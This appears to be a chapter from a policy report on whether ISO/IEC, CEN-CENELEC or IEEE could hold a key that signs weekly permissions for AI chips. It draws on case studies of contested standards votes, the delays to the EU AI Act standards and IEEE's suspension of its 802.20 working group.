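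The chair and secretariat must act "in a purely international capacity", and neither gives the United States a second vote. Their influence is procedural, since the chair judges consensus and the secretariat circulates papers and runs the committee's own ballots. If Washington wanted to prevent a halt, pressing ANSI to delay a ballot might be more useful than winning one. JTC 1 can move the secretariat to another country by majority vote if ANSI persistently fails to do its job, but that remedy is for months of neglect, and a delay of two or three weeks might be enough to prevent a halt.

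China's influence comes mainly from the standards projects it leads. On 24 November 2026 Sun Wei, an official at the State Administration for Market Regulation, said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Of these, 29 are foundational, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. Fifteen Chinese technical bodies worked on the 49 sectoral standards. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) reports that the 29 foundational standards were in ISO and IEC.

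These are the Chinese government's own figures. The reports don't explain what counts as leading a standard or break down the total by committee, so the total doesn't show China's share of SC 42's 92 documents. Leading a project means proposing it, supplying the project leader and often writing the first draft, which shapes what the other countries argue about but brings no extra votes. The rules also require project leaders to set aside their national position, though this is hard to check.

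Other countries hold offices too. In late 2024, the several groups that SC 42 shares with other committees had leaders from Britain, Japan, Italy, France, South Africa, Switzerland and Australia. SC 42 is fairly independent of any one government. Its weak points are its secretariat and the national bodies that belong to governments, and both would come under more pressure over a weekly signature than they ever have over a vocabulary standard.

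Independence from industry is harder to judge, because there is little public information about who employs the people involved. The official list of SC 42's officers gives each person's national body but no employer. The foreword to ISO/IEC 42001 names the committee that prepared it but no individuals. Participating countries and some outside organizations appoint the experts in a working group, but most experts take part in a personal capacity and do not officially represent whoever appointed them. An outsider therefore can't tell from these documents how many of the drafters worked for companies that sell AI. The workshop route is more open in this respect, since a workshop agreement must list the organizations that took part.

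Industry's influence has some counterweights. Membership dues from national bodies pay for most of the Geneva offices' work, and outside organizations can follow SC 42's work. ISO now lists 26 with the fullest kind of access, up from 19 in late 2024, though none of them can vote. They include Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, but also MedTech Europe, an association of medical device industry groups, and MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks.

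A country can join SC 42 as a participating member at any time. The committee has about 45 voting members, so a dozen new ones could change a result. Companies facing a costly halt would have good reason to encourage friendly national bodies to join. An earlier JTC 1 vote on a Microsoft file format showed how much effort companies will put into winning a ballot.

### Appeals against a halt, or against the lack of one

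If SC 42 voted to withhold its signature, national bodies could appeal to JTC 1, then to a technical management board, and finally to the governing council of ISO or IEC. They could argue that the committee broke its rules, or that its decision harms international trade, safety, health or the environment. Halting the world's industrial AI chips would give them a strong argument on trade.

At each level they have eight weeks to appeal. The secretary-general then has up to four weeks to pass an appeal to a board or council, and the council has 12 weeks to decide. These periods could add up to 44 weeks, not counting the time JTC 1 takes to consider the first appeal or the wait for the technical management board's next meeting. JTC 1 can decide by correspondence or at a plenary, such as the one in São Paulo described in JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026). A final ruling might therefore come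 about halfway through the pause that Buterin has in mind.

It is also unclear whether the chips would stay off during an appeal. Work on a draft standard continues while an appeal is under way, but the rules don't cover a decision with immediate effects outside the committee. ISO and IEC would have to settle this before accepting a key.

Members can also appeal against inaction, so a single participating country could challenge SC 42 if it kept signing despite strong evidence of danger. This is an advantage on the accountability test, but the appeal would take just as long, and the harm could occur before it was decided.

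SC 42 is weakest in its authority to enforce decisions. JTC 1 can disband it by a two-thirds vote if the technical management boards approve, and SC 42 has little power over its own members. A country that fails to vote on an important ballot gets a reminder. If it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an observer, but it can ask for its full membership back a year later. That penalty may be enough to make countries vote on data quality, but it would not stop a government from ordering its chip makers to leave out the security circuit.

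The public would see little of how SC 42 reached its decision. Journalists may not attend meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on the positions that others took. If the secretary records a meeting, the recording must be destroyed once the minutes are approved. These rules let engineers change their minds without embarrassment, which is useful when they are discussing vocabulary. After a halt, the same rules would stop participants from telling people who lost money, or who thought the halt came too late, how other countries had argued.

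## Two contested ISO/IEC votes: a Microsoft file format and two NSA ciphers

SC 42 has not yet had to make a decision that would cost anyone a great deal of money. Its parent committee, JTC 1, has more experience of pressure. It approved a file format that Microsoft wanted about 15 months after the proposal arrived, while the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed to get two ciphers approved after trying for three and a half years.

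### A 6,000-page format on the fast track

Office Open XML is the format in which recent versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint save documents. Some governments wanted to keep their files in open formats, and OpenDocument, a rival format that IBM and Sun supported, was already an ISO standard. Microsoft took its format to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as an Ecma standard and submitted the text, more than 6,000 pages long, to JTC 1 on 20 December 2006. Under JTC 1's fast-track procedure, a text from outside skips the drafting stages and goes almost directly to a vote of all national bodies.

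Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces a memo by the chief executives of ISO and IEC describing what happened next. Countries had 30 days to point out conflicts with existing standards, and 20 national bodies replied. The secretariat could have called a meeting about the conflicts, but decided that only the countries could settle them and opened a five-month ballot. The format had failed both tests when the ballot closed on 2 September 2007. Of the participating countries that voted, 53% were in favour, short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were negative, just over the limit of a quarter.

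*OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) reports that eleven countries upgraded from observer to participating member in the last two weeks. Nine of them voted yes, one voted no and one abstained. *ooXML* (Leenaars, 2007) counts 14 noes among the 30 countries that were already members. Together these figures imply a split of 17 to 15 among all participating countries and 8 to 14 without the newcomers, who therefore raised support from about 36% to 53%. Edge found the timing suspicious but could only speculate about whether Microsoft was behind it.

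### Twenty new members in Sweden

There is better evidence of what happened inside Sweden's national body. A working group at the Swedish Standards Institute decided how the country would vote, and a company could join it for about $2,500. Linux Pro Magazine's *Allegations of Microsoft Influencing Vote on OpenXML in Sweden* (2007) reports that the campaign group FFII counted 23 new members at the deciding meeting, about 20 of them Microsoft partners. The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007) reports that the working group approved the format by 25 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions. If all 20 partners voted yes, the remaining votes were 6 to 5 against. Twenty joining fees come to about $50,000, a trivial sum for a large company that expects to lose money from a halt to AI chips.

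A Microsoft employee had offered partners "marketing contributions" if they joined and voted. Neowin's *Swedes invalidate OOXML vote over fraud allegations* also reports the response of Jason Matusow, Microsoft's standards director. He admitted that two such messages went out, but said that they broke company policy and that Microsoft had told the recipients to ignore them. In BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007), he also argued that IBM had urged companies to join too, that the Swedish rules allowed it, and that all members voted their conscience.

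The institute's board annulled the vote three days after the meeting because one participant had voted more than once. In the press release that OS2World (2007) translated, the board explained that it had acted solely on its rule of one vote per member. It did not object to 20 companies joining at the last minute. There was no time for a new vote, so Sweden abstained.

### A week in Geneva

The format got a second chance because JTC 1's rules provided for a meeting to resolve comments after a failed ballot. The national bodies had sent 3,500 comments, and Ecma's project editor had prepared 1,027 responses. Delegates met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008 to go through the responses. South Africa later calculated that 40 hours of meetings left less than two and a half minutes for each response, and counted only 67 that delegates had discussed. Brazil counted 189 that the meeting had dealt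 with in some way and 838 that it had settled by a default vote. Delegates had approved the use of the default vote by 29 votes to none, with 2 abstentions.

Countries then had until 29 March to change their votes. This time 75% of the participating countries that voted approved the format, and only 14% of all votes were against it. If 32 participating countries voted, as in September, the split was 24 to 8, and the format would have failed if three of the 24 had voted no.

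ISO (2008) attributed the change to the revisions made in Geneva, which covered countries' stated priorities, such as accessibility and date formats. Microsoft's *Ecma Office Open XML Document Format Appears to Win Approval* (2008) cited more than 14 months of intensive review and the support of 86% of the national bodies that voted. The American committee, which included the government's standards institute, NIST, approved the revised text by 11 votes to 4 (NIST, 2008).

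*News flash* (Leenaars, 2008) reports that the chair of the Norwegian committee protested against Norway's vote, and lists China, India, Brazil, Canada, South Africa and Iran among the countries still opposed. These six had about 40% of the world's population, but each country had one vote, so they could not stop the standard. EDRi's *OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO* reported that the European Commission asked several national standards bodies, including Norway's, about alleged irregularities.

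Microsoft's influence on the final result is hard to determine. The late joiners were not enough to win in 2007, and the 2008 result came from about seven participating countries switching from no to yes after real changes to the text. Sweden is the clearest case of a company's partners changing a country's position, but that vote was not counted.

But a company trying to prevent a halt would have an easier job. Microsoft needed two-thirds of the participating countries to vote yes. If the committee signed by default, the company would need only enough no votes to defeat a proposal to withhold the signature. Suppose 36 of SC 42's 45 participating countries wanted a halt. Four new members voting no would raise the opposition from 9 of 45 to 13 of 49, or 26.5%, and the halt would fail.

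### Four appeals, twelve weeks

The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. South Africa objected to the default vote in Geneva and to the ability of large multinationals "to influence many national bodies". Venezuela complained that countries had been given far too much to read in the time allowed. India made a narrower complaint about the final text, which the rules required to go out within a month of the Geneva meeting. Almost three months later nobody had seen it, so India could not tell whether it had grounds to appeal against the contents.

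The chief executives, Alan Bryden of ISO and Aharon Amit of IEC, recommended on 30 June 2008 that the boards reject all four. They argued that the process had followed JTC 1's rules and that the national bodies had decided the outcome "under their own responsibility". They agreed that the final text was not available, but considered this irrelevant because the countries had voted on the original draft and the changes agreed in Geneva. On Venezuela's complaint about time, they replied that this was for the national bodies to judge, and that those bodies had done so by voting.

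This position is reasonable for an association of national bodies, which cannot easily police how each member decides. But it leaves an appellant with no remedy if a company has influenced the votes, because the chief executives answered the complaint by pointing to the vote itself. South Africa also wanted countries to take part for a minimum period before they could vote on a fast-track text. The chief executives set such proposals aside as not relevant to the appeals.

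An appeal needed the support of two-thirds of the ISO and IEC management boards to go to a conciliation panel. None came close on the IEC board. *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals* (Updegrove, 2008) shows that of its 15 members, four, including Brazil, wanted to take Brazil's appeal further, three South Africa's, three Venezuela's and two India's. Sweden supported none, but asked for a review of the fast-track rules because the same confusion could arise again. ISO and IEC announced the rejections on 15 August in a joint release, reproduced in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (Updegrove, 2008), and said the experience would help them improve their procedures.

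The boards decided 12 weeks after South Africa submitted its appeal, and ISO and IEC did not publish the standard until then. The current time limits could add up to 44 weeks. If ISO and IEC treated a vote to withhold a chip signature the same way, an appeal that took as long as South Africa's could keep the chips running for 12 weeks.

In these appeals, the boards were very reluctant to reopen a decision that countries had voted for. That reluctance would help a halt last if it took effect immediately, but it would help much less with accountability. A country that thought the halt was a mistake would probably be told that the members had considered the matter and voted.

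### Two ciphers from the NSA

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble data one fixed-size block at a time. NSA researchers began designing two block ciphers, Simon and Speck, in 2011 for devices with very little computing power, and published them in 2013. In late 2014 the American national body proposed to SC 27, JTC 1's subcommittee for information security, that they be added to ISO/IEC 29192-2, a standard for lightweight ciphers.

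The committee's members had reason to be suspicious of the NSA. Ashur and Luykx, who took part in the committee's work, recall in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that ISO standardized Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA, in November 2005. Two years later, mathematicians showed that Dual EC could hide a backdoor that would let someone who knew its secret read protected messages. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described NSA efforts to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption, and ISO then withdrew its approval of Dual EC.

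Experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all close American allies, worried that the NSA was promoting Simon and Speck because it knew how to break them. Menn (2017) reported this for Reuters in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, based on interviews and emails. The Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman said "I don't trust the designers" in the longer version, which iTnews published as *NSA backs down in encryption row*. ANSI, the American national body, said it had forwarded the proposal without endorsing it.

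The NSA also published neither a security analysis of the ciphers nor the reasons for their design. Designers of new ciphers normally publish both, a practice that ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* describes as practically mandatory. Two of the ciphers' designers, both NSA employees, became editors of the project, so they were also responsible for answering other countries' objections.

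At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, they argued that explaining the design was not the designers' job. About half of the experts who had commented wanted more information. In April 2016, experts meeting in Tampa voted 16 to 8, with 8 abstentions, to write another draft before asking countries to vote. The editors then dropped the versions with 48-bit blocks, and the first national ballot opened in December.

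| Ballot closed | For | Against | Share in favour | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% | The proposal was one vote short of two-thirds. The NSA dropped every version except those with 128-bit blocks |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% | The proposal passed two-thirds, but the committee ordered another ballot because serious objections remained |
| February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% | The working group cancelled the project |

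In the first of these ballots, another 26 national bodies abstained. Many national bodies lack the expertise to judge a cipher, so they abstain or approve by default. Because abstentions don't count, eight of 49 countries were enough to block the proposal. Few national bodies are likely to have people who can judge whether a new AI system is dangerous, so a similarly small group might decide a vote on chips.

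The NSA eventually supplied a paper on the design, but it mostly cited work outsiders had already published. The argument then turned to safety margins. A cipher scrambles each block in repeated rounds, and its safety margin is the share of those rounds that no known attack can reach. The NSA put the margin above 25% for every version. Using figures from the agency's paper, committee experts calculated a margin below 20% for every version of Speck. The editors replied that the experts had misunderstood the paper.

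At a meeting in Berlin in October 2017, experts asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later found, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer either question. In April 2018 the working group met in Wuhan, with the editors attending by Skype. Eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four wanted another ballot and four abstained. SC 27 later confirmed the decision.

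The working group defended the decision on procedural grounds, saying that moving forward required consensus, that the designers had refused requests for more information, and that the dispute was damaging ISO's reputation and affecting other projects. It added that the decision was not a judgment on the ciphers' security or quality.

The NSA emphasized that last point in its *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*, noting that a solid majority had supported the ciphers in all three ballots and that more than 70 papers backed its view of their security. It also said it knew of no way to exploit them. The British delegate Chris Mitchell had made a similar case to Reuters, pointing out that nobody had broken the ciphers, but also said that trust in American government participants had become "non-existent".

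The NSA had a point, since its opponents never showed that either cipher was unsafe. They rejected the ciphers because the NSA had a bad record and would not answer questions. A key holder would need to be able to refuse on similar grounds, because the evidence behind a warning about an AI system may well be incomplete, with the developer unwilling to share the rest. The case also suggests that the committee is independent of any one government.

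The argument over the ciphers took three and a half years, during which about 180 weekly signatures would have come due. The opponents could wait because the ciphers stayed out of the standard in the meantime. Countries that wanted a halt would not have that advantage if the committee signed by default, because the signatures would continue while they argued.

The refusal also applied to only one standard. In November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan meeting, ISO published two other standards for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, the small chips that track goods in warehouses, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A government that lost a vote on chips in SC 42 could likewise try JTC 1 or the technical management boards.

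## Europe's AI Act standards and their missed deadline

Unlike the fights over Office Open XML and the NSA's ciphers, Europe's work on AI standards had a legal deadline, which the responsible committee missed.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its sister organization for electrical technology, CENELEC, set up that committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021 to write AI standards. Both are private organizations whose members are the national bodies of 34 countries, and they are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC.

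### Ten subjects and 69 days

EU product laws usually set out goals and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks for a standard, reviews the result and cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. A standard that completes this process is called a harmonised standard, and a company is legally presumed to comply with the law only if it follows one. Other companies have to demonstrate compliance themselves.

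The AI Act places detailed duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. On 22 May 2023, before the Act passed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support these duties. The request covered ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system complies). The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems.

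In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission that work on the standards was well behind schedule. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) kept the same ten subjects and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days later. It also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to update their work plan, so the updated plan and the finished standards were due at about the same time.

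The new deadline was never realistic. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported in April that CEN and CENELEC expected to finish in 2026. When the deadline passed, none of the ten standards had reached public enquiry, the stage when anyone in a member country can comment on a draft.

Commission officials blamed the delay largely on a shortage of technical experts. The Substack newsletter adamleonsmith instead attributed it to the complexity of the standards, the difficulty of reaching consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements in the Act that no existing international project covered. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

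### One published standard

EN 18286, the first standard to be approved, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems. Its public enquiry ran from autumn 2025 to 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC approved the text in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. That was almost 41 months after the original request. EN 18286 covers only one of the ten subjects, although the sentence "This standard changes everything" appears in CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

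The table below combines two snapshots of the whole set. The first comes from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), written for people who follow JTC 21. The second comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
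| Quality management | In enquiry until 22 January 2026 | Published |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | One joint draft, due to enter enquiry on 23 January 2026 | Three separate drafts |
| Accuracy and robustness | One joint draft, due to enter enquiry on 11 February 2026 | A draft on computer vision, but no general draft among the main projects |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry due by February 2026 | Draft |
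| Risk management | Working group still dealing with more than 400 requests for reconsideration | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | Complete redraft under way after the Commission asked for improvements | Draft |
| Datasets | Working draft due by early 2026 | Draft, with a separate draft on bias |

The July list doesn't give each draft's stage, but EN 18286 offers a rough guide to where the drafts stood in December 2026. It was adopted about eight months after its enquiry began, and took legal effect a little under a year after that same start. At that pace, a draft that entered enquiry on schedule in January 2026 could be a finished standard by December, but would probably not take legal effect until around the end of the year. The drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and datasets had further to go. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the whole set available in the fourth quarter of 2026, and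 by 5 December they had less than four weeks left.

### What the shortcuts cost

CEN and CENELEC had tried to speed up the drafting. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures". A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally do the drafting, would then receive the texts "for information and final comments".

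The boards also allowed JTC 21's drafts to go to publication without a formal vote if they get a positive result at enquiry. Normally, as at ISO and IEC, the committee revises a draft after the enquiry and the national bodies then vote on the revised version. Under the shortcut, the committee leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard.

A national body might point out during the enquiry that a cybersecurity draft ignores a common kind of attack. If enough other countries approve the draft, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without fixing the gap. Once the Commission has cited it, companies can rely on it as evidence of compliance until a better version comes out. This weakens the part of consensus that matters most to ISO and IEC, because a majority no longer has to resolve a serious objection before going ahead.

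JTC 21 also set aside contributions on specific AI risks so that it could finish the risk management standard sooner. It planned to use them in a separate risk catalogue that it would start in 2026. Companies may therefore get instructions for managing risks some time before the catalogue. At a meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, the committee adopted a calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments.

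CEN and CENELEC described the October measures as temporary and consulted consumer, union and small-business groups about them. The two bodies don't seem to have needed the voting shortcut for EN 18286, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

The shortcuts were less risky than they look because the Commission checks the result. It agreed to assess each requested draft before enquiry, and it can refuse to cite the finished standard. If the European Parliament or a member state objects after citation, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference. A standards body with a chip key could take the same shortcuts, but its signature would take effect at once, without a prior review like the Commission's.

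### Why the EU did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42 published an international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, seven months after the Commission's first request. Adopting it would have given the EU a finished text about two and a half years before EN 18286.

The Commission's request allowed CEN and CENELEC to build on ISO and IEC texts only where these were compatible with the Act's definitions and objectives and with "Union values and principles". The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of meeting the Act's quality management duty, finding "foundational differences" in the meaning of "risk" and in the overall purpose of the two management systems.

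ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organization's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that insures itself against discrimination claims reduces a risk to its own objectives without making its job applicants any safer from discrimination.

JTC 21 made some use of international work. Between November 2025 and February 2026 it held an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard, which would not carry the legal presumption of conformity. It let ISO and IEC lead some projects, including one on logging. SC 42's logging standard was still under development in July 2026, so relying on an international committee did not always save time.

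The EU supports international standards in principle, but it rejected the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 when its own law was at stake. A key holder might have similar trouble getting its decisions accepted. If ISO or IEC refused to sign for the world's AI chips, European officials might decide that the signers had used a definition of danger that Europe does not share. They would be more tempted to disagree than they were over ISO/IEC 42001, because rejecting that standard caused the EU some delay, while accepting a halt would do it far more harm.

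### Who writes the European standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organization, published its findings on JTC 21 in January 2025. In July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies" and that Big Tech was overrepresented in JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

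The European Commission (2025) had told CEO that groups with expertise in fundamental rights were taking part "much more than for other product safety regulations". In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it also cited a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the survey, civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

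This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The Commission gave no response rate, and the full results are on an internal platform closed to the public. It is also unclear who counts as "independent"; a freelance consultant with a technology company as a client might qualify. Even an accurate headcount would not measure influence, because of the gap in paid time that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewee described.

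Outsiders can't settle the question because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics either, although seven of its officials observe the committee. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing who other participants are or who they work for, unless the information is in the official minutes or the person agrees.

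The Commission defended industry's role by arguing that companies have the expertise to turn legal requirements into technical ones and are the main users of the standards. CEO had suggested applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude anyone who provides AI systems. A key holder would face the same problem, since many of the people best able to judge dangerous AI systems work for the companies that build them.

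In their reply, annexed to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC discussed openness but gave no breakdown of the experts' employers. They cited their confidentiality rules and said they had gone beyond their usual practice to inform the public, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the union newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

Groups outside industry have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU also funds some of the work, with grants averaging €1.37 million a year for the consumer organization ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. These grants cover all standards, not just AI.

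ETUC still finds it hard to change the text of a standard. It believes only "professional" standardizers have the resources to take part, according to slides from a January 2026 event (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). The national bodies cast the votes, and ETUC doesn't have 34 experts, one to argue its case in each body. It can issue a formal opinion, but the slides describe this right as "nice to have" with "limited teeth".

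The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the secrecy complaint. In a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she raised the lack of public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had ruled in March 2024 that the public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards. But the Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

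The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarizes the decision of 25 November 2026. Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. By then the inquiry had taken 14 months, and EN 18286 had been in legal effect for six weeks. The EU gives critics more ways to complain than ISO does, but they are no faster.

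### Who decided when the committee was late

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules that can replace harmonised standards, without waiting for JTC 21. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The EU could also have let the high-risk duties start on time, because companies are allowed to comply without harmonised standards. Instead, on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of those duties to the availability of standards and other support. JTC 21's delays would then also have delayed the law, giving companies that wanted to put off their duties a reason to slow the committee down. Sign-by-default would give chip companies the same incentive.

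The final law postponed the duties to fixed dates. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). A second group of high-risk duties moved to August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system still took effect on 2 August 2026. The whole Act had been due to apply by August 2027, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) now gives 2028.

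The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in setting up national authorities and compliance-checking systems, as well as late standards, as reasons for the postponement. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the requirements for high-risk systems are still excessive and that the EU has only delayed them.

Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the original start date and about 36 weeks after the Commission proposed the law.

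When the standards body failed to deliver, elected legislators and governments decided what to do, and meanwhile companies could keep selling high-risk systems without the new duties. A chip scheme would have to resolve the same problem within days. If governments could sign in place of a deadlocked key holder, they would hold the real power, and much of the reason for choosing an international body would disappear. If no one could sign in its place, the outcome would depend entirely on what the scheme does by default without a signature.

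On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clearer rules on using common specifications as a fallback. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the aim is to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. EN 18286 took less time than that, at just over three years from request to adoption.

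## IEEE: a suspended working group and the Huawei restriction

Nobody could speed up Europe's AI committee when it fell behind, but IEEE has deliberately stopped one of its own. In June 2006 the IEEE Standards Board suspended a working group after complaints that one company dominated it. This is the best evidence that a standards body can act in an emergency, though the suspension stopped only a committee's work and did not switch off any equipment. In 2019 IEEE acted even faster when it restricted Huawei's staff because of a US government decision.

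### How IEEE approves a standard

An IEEE standard starts with a project authorization request, a form that sets out what the standard will cover and why anyone needs it. The New Standards Committee, which advises the Standards Board, reviews the form, and the board authorizes the project for up to four years. A working group then writes the draft, and a separate ballot group votes on it. Engineers can join the ballot group without having worked on the draft. A review committee checks that everyone followed the procedure, and the board gives final approval.

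Like Buterin's scheme, IEEE relies on permissions that expire unless someone renews them. IEEE renews them every few years rather than weekly, and when one lapses, the only loss is an unfinished document.

A draft passes only if at least 75% of the ballot group return a vote, fewer than 30% of the returned votes are abstentions, and at least 75% of the yes and no votes are in favour. If all members of a group of 100 vote yes or no, 26 noes defeat the draft. If only 75 reply and 22 of them abstain, 40 yes votes are enough to pass it and 14 noes are enough to block it. Twenty-six members can also defeat it by not replying. IEEE can keep a ballot open longer to collect missing votes, but there is no time for that when a signature is due every week.

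### Complaints about Qualcomm

The 802.20 working group was writing a standard for mobile broadband in fast-moving vehicles. Microwave Journal's *IEEE Modifies Balloting Procedures in IEEE 802.20* gives the target as at least 1 megabit per second, at up to 250 kilometres an hour and 15 kilometres or more from a base station. In January 2006 the chip company Qualcomm submitted a draft. O'Reilly's *IEEE 802.20 Mobile-Fi* describes the draft as Qualcomm's answer to Mobile WiMAX, a competing technology that Intel and Motorola supported.

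Intel and Motorola members appealed, alleging that consultants were improperly voting as a bloc for Qualcomm. Next TV's *802.20 Standards Work Group Halted at IEEE* also reports that the group's chair, Jerry Upton, acknowledged being a Qualcomm consultant. Qualcomm accused Intel and Motorola of stalling a rival to WiMAX, according to Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard*, and both accusations may have been true.

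Each participant in the group had one vote, regardless of who paid for the trip. A company could therefore gain votes by hiring more consultants, and other members could not easily find out who was paying whom.

### One meeting in June

On 5 May 2006, IEEE warned the participants that it suspected their "true affiliations" were not being fully disclosed and that the group was being dominated. It said the Standards Board had been reviewing the situation for several months and that participants should expect "significant changes". Steve Mills, the board's chair, repeated the warning on 9 June and told them that the board had met in closed session the day before and reached several decisions (Mills, 2006, *Update on IEEE 802.20*).

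On 15 June, the participants learned that the board had suspended the group until 1 October, which cancelled its July and September meetings. Mills (2006), in *Status of 802.20*, gave two main reasons for the suspension. The group had become far more contentious than IEEE groups normally are, with three appeals pending, and a preliminary investigation had found a lack of transparency, possible "dominance" and other irregularities.

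Mills cited no specific rule, only the board's obligation to ensure a fair and open process. That was enough to suspend a committee that existed because the board had authorized it. But if a cloud company's chips were stopped, its lawyers would ask in court which clause allowed the halt.

The board also froze everyone's participation credits, so nobody gained or lost voting rights during the suspension. Mills argued that without a pause, participants might waste months on decisions that the appeals would later undo. Pausing a committee did little harm and could be reversed, but the owner of a data centre left idle by a halt would not see it that way.

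### Rebuilding the group

In July Mills invited the committee that supervises the 802 family of network standards, which includes Wi-Fi, to give its views in September. A live presentation could last 15 minutes, with at least 15 more for questions.

On 15 September the board approved a plan to reorganize the group, according to Government Technology's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward*. The board replaced all the officers and dissolved the balloting groups. Participants would have to disclose at each meeting anyone who had directly or indirectly requested, paid for or sponsored their presence. The IEEE 802 Executive Committee later spelled out that one person could have several affiliations. SC 42 and JTC 21 publish nothing comparable about their experts' employers, so IEEE does better on this point at exposing industry influence.

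The IEEE then had to find supervisors without a stake in the dispute. The IEEE 802 Executive Committee's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* (2006) describes a telephone meeting on 20 October at which members disclosed possible conflicts. Only two of those attending had no apparent conflict. The others left the call, and those two decided who could take part in decisions on 802.20. They cleared eleven members, including themselves, and ruled out seven. The supervisors could also count all of a dominating organization's votes as one.

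Eleven people were enough to supervise one working group, but letting two people decide who may vote on a worldwide halt would be much harder to defend.

On 23 October, the IEEE Standards Association's *Chair Named to Lead IEEE 802.20 Working Group* (2006) announced Arnold Greenspan, a member of the Standards Board, as the new chair. The group could restart at a meeting in Dallas in the week of 12 November. By then someone had appealed against the removal of the officers and the halting of a ballot, according to the IEEE 802.20 Working Group's *Draft Minutes* (2006), but the group went ahead without waiting for the rulings.

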